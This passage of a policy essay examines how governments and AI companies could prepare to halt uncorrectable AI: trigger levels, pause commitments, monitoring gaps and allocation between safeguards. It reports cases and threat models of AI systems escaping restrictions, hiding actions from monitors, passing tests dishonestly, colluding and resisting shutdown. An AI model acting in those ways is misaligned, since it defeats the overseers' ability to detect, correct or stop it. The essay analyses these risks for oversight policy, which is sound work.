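| Incident reports and audits | How long companies take to find serious faults | Two companies each take more than 30 days | Systems can hide faults from auditors |
| Approval before large training runs | How well tests predict behaviour in use | Tests miss serious faults in two successive models | A dangerous system can pass any test the regulator sets |
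| Temporary halt to large training runs | Whether repairs hold and rivals comply | Outside reviewers confirm the repairs, so training restarts in stages | Someone can build a dangerous system on computers that nobody monitors, or one has already escaped |

If the town misses a trigger, it may flood, but it can survive. A government that misses one can move to the next action late and repair the damage if AI is correctable. If AI is uncorrectable, a single escaped system could make every action in the table useless at once, so each trigger has to be set with a margin before the point in the last column. A government also has to prepare the later actions while the earlier ones still work, as the town does by keeping its land free.

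The pathway should allow people to relax controls as well as tighten them. A company is more likely to accept a halt if it knows what evidence would allow it to resume, and a government that could only tighten controls would have good reason to hesitate before imposing any.

### The lead-time problem

AI capability is harder to plan for than a sea that rises by the same amount each year, because it has been growing exponentially. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them, was doubling about every four months.

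Halting capacity means the legal, technical and institutional means to stop AI development or use quickly. Suppose it takes 18 months to build. In that time, the length of task AI can complete grows by a factor of

$$2^{18/4}\approx 23.$$

A government that starts building only when AI reaches the danger level will therefore be ready when AI is about 23 times past it. To be ready in time, it has to start at

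$$\text{trigger level}=\text{danger level}\times2^{-L/d},$$

where $L$ is the time needed before a halt can take effect and $d$ is the doubling time. If AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a working month, the trigger should be at seven hours. Few ministers would begin preparing for a halt because a computer could do a day's work.

The table shows where the trigger belongs under other assumptions, always with a danger level of 160 hours.

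| Time before a halt can take effect | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 27 hours | 7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 40 hours |
| 1 month | 145 hours | 135 hours | 127 hours |

The best argument for building capacity early seems to me to be that it gives a government more time to gather evidence before deciding whether to halt AI. With a four-month doubling time, a government that could order and enforce a halt within a month could wait until AI reached 135 hours. It would have 17 more months to gather evidence than a government that still had to build all of its capacity, so it would be less likely to halt AI by mistake. Building the capacity doesn't itself stop anyone's research, so a government hardly needs a trigger to start.

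Eighteen months may be optimistic, since Winter and Bullock expect institutions to need years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts how slowly institutions move with how fast AI is improving. He notes that AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years.

The trigger also has to allow for the time between tests. If officials test AI every three months, it could pass the trigger almost three months before they find out. Adding three months to the 18 lowers the trigger from seven hours to about four. The calculation assumes steady progress. If AI began to speed up its own development during the 18 months, a trigger based on the old doubling time would be too high.

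Uncertainty about the danger level can matter as much as the time needed to build the capacity to act. If researchers can only narrow the level to between 40 and 640 hours, the range spans a factor of 16, or 16 months of progress. A cautious government would have to base its trigger on the lower figure and set it at less than two hours.

Task length is also only an indirect sign of danger. One system might do month-long tasks and always accept shutdown, while a weaker one might copy itself to other computers and hide. Policymakers would be sensible to use task length to decide when preparations should be complete, and to base the halt itself on more direct evidence, such as a system that resists correction or tests that no longer predict behaviour.

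### If-then commitments and the coordination gap

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action when a stated condition occurs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made such commitments in their safety policies. Each policy defines levels of dangerous capability and specifies which safeguards a model must have when it reaches them, who decides, and what documents the decision-makers need.

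In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these commitments deal mainly with preventing failures inside one company and include little about how different organisations would act together if prevention failed. They also treat each type of danger separately, although a cyberattack could disable a biological laboratory's safety systems. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Nobody has agreed how serious that would be or who should respond.

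Suppose the developer plans to ask a cloud company to switch off the machines running the copy, the cloud company plans to wait for a court order, and the government assumes the developer will handle it. Each plan sounds reasonable by itself, but together they leave the copy running.

Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would compare plans beforehand. A public authority would write a set of scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts and test the plans in exercises. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

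Like Tan's deposit, such a bond has the advantage that a company could lose it before any catastrophe. But someone would have to notice quickly that the trigger had been met.

Knowing what others will do can also make cooperation more likely. Mengesha cites experiments in which people contribute money to avoid a shared climate disaster. They contribute much less when they don't know where the threshold is, because each expects the others to hold back. With a registry, companies could see at what point their rivals had promised to stop, which might make them more willing to stop there too, even though they still wouldn't know where AI becomes uncorrectable.

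He acknowledges that the registry has weaknesses. Organisations might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and industry might try to keep awkward scenarios off the list. He still thinks that openness could help a lot without legal force, and that a few willing countries or companies could start without waiting for a world agreement. Other fields offer partial models. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents. But those systems developed over decades, and much of that development followed disasters.

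### How company promises and pauses held up in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This exempts it during a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that in June the company asked developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. Anthropic also warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on.

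OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. While assessing Astra in August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached that level, in a statement quoted on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. This wording is useful for a trigger because doubt then leads to more caution, whereas waiting for proof would have let OpenAI continue the work while it was unsure.

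The company had also just had the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also tightened security and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored activity needs. OpenAI released Astra the next month, so the trigger led to stronger safeguards and some delay, but no lasting stop.

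In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after one of them got around its internet restrictions. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this only on 23 October. By then METR and Redwood Research had disclosed several weaknesses from an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pause evidently improved security, but OpenAI alone decided when security was good enough to resume training.

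On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Encouragingly, staff could stop a product that the company had already put so much work into. But halting a release does not prevent harm during internal tests, which is when the Hugging Face incident happened.

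Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that no particular security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

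Amodei's proposed law would set the equivalent wait at 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 8 per cent in 14 days and by 40 to 70 per cent in 60 to 90 days. Either wait gives people some time to study a new model before it helps build another, but not enough time for a government to build a halting capacity it didn't already have.

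Companies stopped work in 2026, sometimes to their real disadvantage, which counts against the view that competition makes every pause impossible. But most were reacting to frightening events or made the choice at the time, so their decisions are weaker evidence that a company would obey a trigger it had set years before, especially one requiring a stop of more than a few weeks.

### How triggers fail

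A trigger is of little use if people can't agree whether it has been met. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The article also reports that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

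Even a clear measurement can give false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator tests a safe system every month and it has a 3 per cent chance of failing each test by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1-0.97^{12}\approx31\%.$$

Requiring two failures in a row would reduce the false alarm rate to about 1 per cent. But if a dangerous system fails each test 80 per cent of the time, this rule would stop it only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent if one failure in two tests were enough. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up. A good compromise would be a brief suspension after one failure and a longer halt after two.

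Triggers can also fail because nobody is monitoring for them. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and left out some training and other work in which models used tools. METR and Redwood found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Mengesha adds that without steady funding, continuous monitoring tends to become occasional checks. Train drivers must hold a handle that stops the train if they let go. A similar rule for AI would stop a system whenever its monitoring stopped reporting, so disabling the monitors would also trigger a stop.

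Commercial pressure works against triggers both before and after companies set them. Mengesha argues that managers like vague commitments because they can reinterpret them when competition increases. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic announced its six-week November delay 11 days after raising $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. That was a promising start for a company with new shareholders to satisfy, but an indefinite delay would be much harder to explain to them.

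Finally, a trigger may be met without anyone having a duty to act. OpenAI's essay says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But according to Diario TI, the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would discover that it couldn't, or why it would then stop. Without a stated test, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has broken its promise.

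EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by that date. The policy could include such a test. Amodei also wants a law that would let public agencies, or testers they license, block the training or release of a model, while OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement between companies. A law seems more likely to hold, because a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February.

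Giving someone legal authority to act doesn't ensure that they will use it in time. On 20 September OpenAI's staff had the power to stop a training run and still took hours to decide. A law could name the official who must respond, set a deadline, stop the run automatically if the deadline passed without a decision, and keep it stopped while people debated what to do.

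## Dividing effort between measures for different cases

Even a well-written law needs inspectors to enforce it and engineers to repair the systems it stops. Governments have limited money, staff and political influence, so they must divide these between measures that help if AI is correctable and measures that help if it isn't. Charities and AI companies face the same choice on a smaller scale.

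In this example, all the numbers are invented. A government has 10 units to spend. Testing and repair help only if AI is correctable, which has a 60 per cent chance, and halting capacity helps only if it isn't. If each unit does as much good as the one before, $x$ units of testing and repair and $y$ units of halting capacity have an expected benefit of

$$0.6x+0.4y.$$

Each unit does more good in testing and repair, so the government should spend all 10 there, even if the chance is only 51 per cent.

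In practice the first units usually achieve the most, because people tend to deal with the most obvious dangers first. Suppose the benefit follows the square root of spending, so that four times the money does only twice as much good. The government should then maximise $0.6\sqrt{x}+0.4\sqrt{y}$, which it does when a little extra money would do equal good in either place:

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{x}}=\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{y}},\qquad \frac{x}{y}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^2=\frac94.$$

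The best split is therefore about 6.9 units for testing and repair and 3.1 for halting capacity.

The government doesn't have to get the split exactly right. The best split has an expected benefit of 2.28, an even split 2.24, and spending everything on testing and repair 1.90. An even split also does equally well whichever case is real, so it is the best choice under both maximin and minimax regret. An official who distrusts the 60 per cent figure can divide the money evenly and lose only about 2 per cent of the expected benefit.

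How much good each measure does in its own case matters as much as how likely the case is. If halting capacity did one and a half times as much good as testing for the same money, that would offset the lower probability of its case, and the even split would be best. So people who think AI is probably correctable can still have good reason to pay for halting capacity.

### Measures that need a minimum budget

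Halting capacity may achieve nothing until most of it is in place. Inspectors who can enter half of the world's largest data centres can't enforce a halt if developers can move their work to the other half. If halting capacity has no benefit below 5 units of spending, and a benefit equal to the square root of spending from there on, the best split is 5 and 5. The 3.1 units that made sense before would now be wasted. Spending 4 units on it would give the government an expected benefit of 1.47, less than the 1.90 it would get by ignoring halting capacity.

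If halting capacity needs 9 units of a 10-unit budget, the government should spend nothing on it. Paying for it would leave one unit for testing and repair, and the expected benefit would be 1.80, slightly less than the 1.90 from testing and repair alone. But if the budget rose to 10.6 units, the government should spend 9 on halting capacity. Two officials who agreed about AI but expected slightly different budgets could therefore give opposite advice.

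Several funders who can each afford 3 units should combine their money or spend it on something else. Legislators should be similarly careful about giving supporters of a halt a third of what they ask for. Governments can sometimes avoid the problem by starting with parts that are useful by themselves, such as a register of large data centres, which would help safety inspectors even if nobody ever ordered a halt.

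Funders also have to consider what others have already spent. Suppose others have spent 20 units on testing and repair and nothing on halting capacity, and returns again follow the square root of spending, with no minimum. A charity with 10 units brings the total to 30, and the best split is about 20.8 for testing and repair and 9.2 for halting capacity. The charity should therefore put 9.2 of its units into halting capacity. If it applied the original ratio to its own budget, it would put in only 3.1.

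### Safeguards that fail together

People also combine safeguards against the same danger, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards each fail 20 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together 4 per cent of the time. If they always fail for the same reason, they fail together 20 per cent of the time, so the second adds nothing.

Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a problem that disables both safeguards, such as a system that recognises when people are testing it. The rest of the time, each fails independently one time in nine. Each safeguard still fails 20 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that both fail is

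$$0.1+0.9\times\left(\frac19\right)^2\approx 11\%.$$

A third safeguard of the same kind would lower this only to about 10 per cent. One that failed 40 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 4 per cent, so the less reliable safeguard would be the better choice.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far this problem affects alignment, considering seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The table gives their judgements on five of the techniques and four of the conditions.

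| Technique | AI deceives its developers early in training | AI systems collude | Work is about as hard to judge as to do | Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rate the AI's answers | May fail | Unaffected | May fail | May fail |
| Another AI rates the answers | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Two AIs debate before a human judge | Unaffected | May fail | May fail | May fail |
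| Researchers find and alter concepts inside the AI, such as honesty | May fail | Unaffected | Unaffected | May fail |
| "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but has no goals | Unaffected | Unclear | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The first two techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and the alteration of concepts complement each other better, although both depend on good behaviour carrying over from training to use. Scientist AI shares fewer weaknesses with the rest, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies would have little reason to use it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop it.

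They describe these judgements as exploratory and leave out monitoring and safety tests, which might fail for different reasons. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If models began to resist shutdown, for instance, developers would benefit from having another training method ready.

Government measures can share weaknesses too. Audits, approval before training and triggers for a halt may all depend on the same tests, so a system that passed those tests dishonestly could get through all three measures. Limits on computing power don't depend on how a system behaves when tested, but they become less effective as better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips. A government that used both kinds of measure would be less exposed to a single failure than one that relied only on measures based on the same tests.

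In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply similar reasoning to human survival. They think people could survive in four main ways. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it extremely powerful. If extremely powerful AI does appear, its goals might lead it to spare people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying them.

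People need only one of these to work. If each has an even chance of failing, and the chances are independent, all four fail about 6 per cent of the time. But intense competition between companies could make a ban, good goals and reliable detection all less likely. Suppose each of those three fails 80 per cent of the time when competition is intense and 20 per cent when it is not, and that the two conditions are equally likely. Each still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is

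$$0.5\times\frac{0.8^3+0.2^3}{2}=13\%.$$

This is double the earlier figure. It also means that money spent on reducing competition could improve three of the four chances at once.

Measures can also work against each other. According to Cappelen and colleagues, people who hope for a ban should use AI accidents to win support for it, while people who rely on detection should try very hard to prevent accidents. Plans to control AI might also bring people into conflict with systems that would otherwise have tolerated them. Reporting near misses could ease the tension over accidents, because it would give campaigners evidence without anyone being harmed.

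### Plans for three levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out one of the best-known plans for dividing effort between possible futures. It described three scenarios because Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, AI could cause a catastrophe, but enough work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

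Anthropic planned a different role in each scenario. If safety proved easy, it would help people get the benefits of AI sooner and turn to problems such as misuse and job losses. In the intermediate scenario, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that its own techniques could not prevent disaster and warn governments and others, so that they could stop dangerous systems from being built.

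Anthropic put most weight on the intermediate scenario because it expected safety research to make the most difference there. This is consistent with the allocation example, where the value of spending depends on how much it achieves as well as on the probability of each case. Anthropic's two main aims were to develop better ways of making AI safe and better ways of finding out how safe it was. The second is useful in all three scenarios, since it could show that existing techniques are enough or that they never will be.

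Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It concluded that people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence to rule it out. Good results on today's models would not meet that standard, which makes it demanding for a company that also sells AI.

In 2023 Anthropic also intended to promise that it would develop more capable models only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, and its plan for the pessimistic scenario has since depended mainly on Amodei's promise to stop if the company came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise relies on the company's own judgement. An alarm from Anthropic would also be of little use unless a government could halt other developers.

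### Plans for different amounts of political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, graded plans by how hard governments and companies were willing to try. Plan D roughly describes the present, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to introduce safety measures. Plan A requires a strong international agreement to slow development, which governments enforce. He tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A.

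These estimates affect whether a group should improve safety under the plan it expects or try to bring about a better plan. Suppose, with invented effects, that a group could do technical research that lowers the risk under Plan D by 3 percentage points, or campaign in a way that raises the chance of Plan A by 10 points. By Greenblatt's first estimates, the campaign would reduce the risk by

$$0.1\times(45-7)=3.8\text{ percentage points},$$

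so the group should campaign. In 2026 he raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19 per cent, because a real agreement would probably be far from ideal. The campaign would then reduce the risk by only 2.6 points, and the research would be better. Both of Greenblatt's figures are informed guesses, so a group with these options would have no strong reason to abandon either.

An international agreement also takes a large minimum effort before it reduces the risk at all. Campaigners may spend years persuading officials without any effect on the risk, then succeed quickly after an accident or an election. The technical work on how to check compliance has to be ready by then, or they may waste the opportunity.

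Greenblatt helped write a much more detailed version, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and safely under a verified agreement. So that outsiders could check their work, the companies would publish almost everything about it except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

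The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, calling it the "least bad plan" it knows of. Timewell explains that the scenario also covers alternatives. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme. In Plan C, the leading developer gives up some of its lead to work on safety, and in Plan D, everyone races at full speed. Plan S is an indefinite halt.

One reader of the announcement praised its detail but thought its political assumptions needed more attention. For Plan A to work, political leaders would have to accept by about 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from relations with China. The reader doubted that most politicians would, and also thought that a government alarmed enough to make such a deal might take over the AI companies instead. If the reader is right, people who support Plan A should put some effort into preparing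 for a future in which it never happens, the case Greenblatt's Plan D was meant for.

### The argument that safety work can make disaster worse

The measures discussed so far are at worst wasteful. In their 2024 paper "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?", Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that under certain assumptions safety work is harmful.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if someone gives it to her, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones. They think efforts to make AI safe may likewise fail to prevent a disaster and make it worse.

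The argument has four premises. First, a serious AI failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen at some point. Second, the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Third, safety measures delay the first failure, so AI is expected to be more powerful when it happens. Fourth, people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse. If all four are true, people should not provide the safety measures.

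The effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and the possible damage grows by half each year. If $p$ is the chance of failure in any year, given that none has happened yet, the expected damage from the first failure is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}p\,(1-p)^{t-1}\,1.5^{\,t-1}=\frac{p}{1-1.5(1-p)}.$$

With a 50 per cent chance of failure each year, the expected damage is 2 units. If safety measures lower the chance to 40 per cent, the average time until the first failure rises only from two years to two and a half, while the expected damage doubles to 4 units.

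Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. In the example, suppose safety measures start with a 40 per cent chance of failure, which halves every year. The chance that the failure never happens is then 39 per cent, and the expected damage is just under 1 unit, less than half the figure without safety measures. The optimists' reply therefore works if progress on safety is fast enough and continues.

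The paper gives reasons to doubt that AI safety will be near-perfect. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment, such as programmers, regulators and devices that cut off power. Achieving near-perfect safety is also much harder than doing harm, as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. AI might help people improve safety, but if its power to protect and its power to harm were roughly equal, a single lapse could be enough to cause a disaster. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but the first premise requires certainty that at least one failure will kill 10,000 people or more.

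A second reply is that people can limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this may sometimes work. If someone fixed handles to the rock face, the climber would be less likely to fall and could also grab one on the way down. But they expect such measures to become inadequate as AI grows more powerful, and some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone.

The third reply is that the first failure isn't the only thing that matters. People might learn more from a larger failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual harm. Preventing small disasters could also be worthwhile even if it didn't prevent large ones. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and someone can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack is then the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues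 agree, but point out that an early AI disaster might lead people to prevent a later one, and that AI that seems safe could attract money and become dangerous sooner.

If people can repair serious faults in AI, safety work prevents deaths and the later failures are survivable. If they can't, there is more reason to worry that safety work will prevent a useful warning, because an early accident with a weaker system might be the only one people get. But leaving AI unsafe to produce that accident would mean accepting thousands of deaths with no assurance that anyone would learn from them. Publishing near misses is a far better way to get warnings, since OpenAI and its overseers learned a good deal from the Hugging Face incident without a disaster on that scale.

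The argument is a stronger objection to some safety work than to the rest. Training models on human ratings makes them less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes them more useful and easier to sell. Researchers have long disputed whether it should count as safety research, and Anthropic has argued that it should. Work of that kind could help AI become more capable. Halting capacity, by contrast, is meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible response. A funder persuaded by their argument should therefore move money towards halting capacity instead of giving up on safety.

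### When weak measures get in the way

Safeguards can also cause accidents directly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) warns that well-meant safeguards can make a system more complicated and its parts more dependent on one another, or concentrate control so that one fault affects everything. For example, a single switch that could stop every AI system in a country would be useful in an emergency, but an attacker who captured it could disable hospitals and power stations. Separate switches for each data centre would take longer to use, but an attacker who captured one could do less damage.

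Visible but weak measures could also reduce political support for strong ones. Once a government has announced an AI safety law, voters may assume that it has dealt with the problem, and legislators may not want to return to the subject. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence could have this effect.

Suppose a weak law would certainly lower the risk of disaster by 1 percentage point, while a strong law would lower it by 10 points but has a 30 per cent chance of passing. Without the weak law, the expected reduction is 3 points. If the weak law passes first and the strong law then has a chance $q$ of passing, the expected reduction is $1+10q$ points, if the two reductions add together. The weak law therefore does more harm than good if it lowers the strong law's chance of passing below 20 per cent.

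It could also raise that chance. A reporting law might reveal incidents that persuade legislators to go further, and an agency set up under it would already have trained staff when a stronger law passed. California's transparency law did not stop Illinois from passing a similar law with independent audits added, which is mildly encouraging.

A legislator who wants strong rules can accept a weak national law more safely if it leaves room for stronger ones, for example by setting a minimum that states may exceed. The new outline of the FRONTIER Act leaves that room, unlike the original bill.
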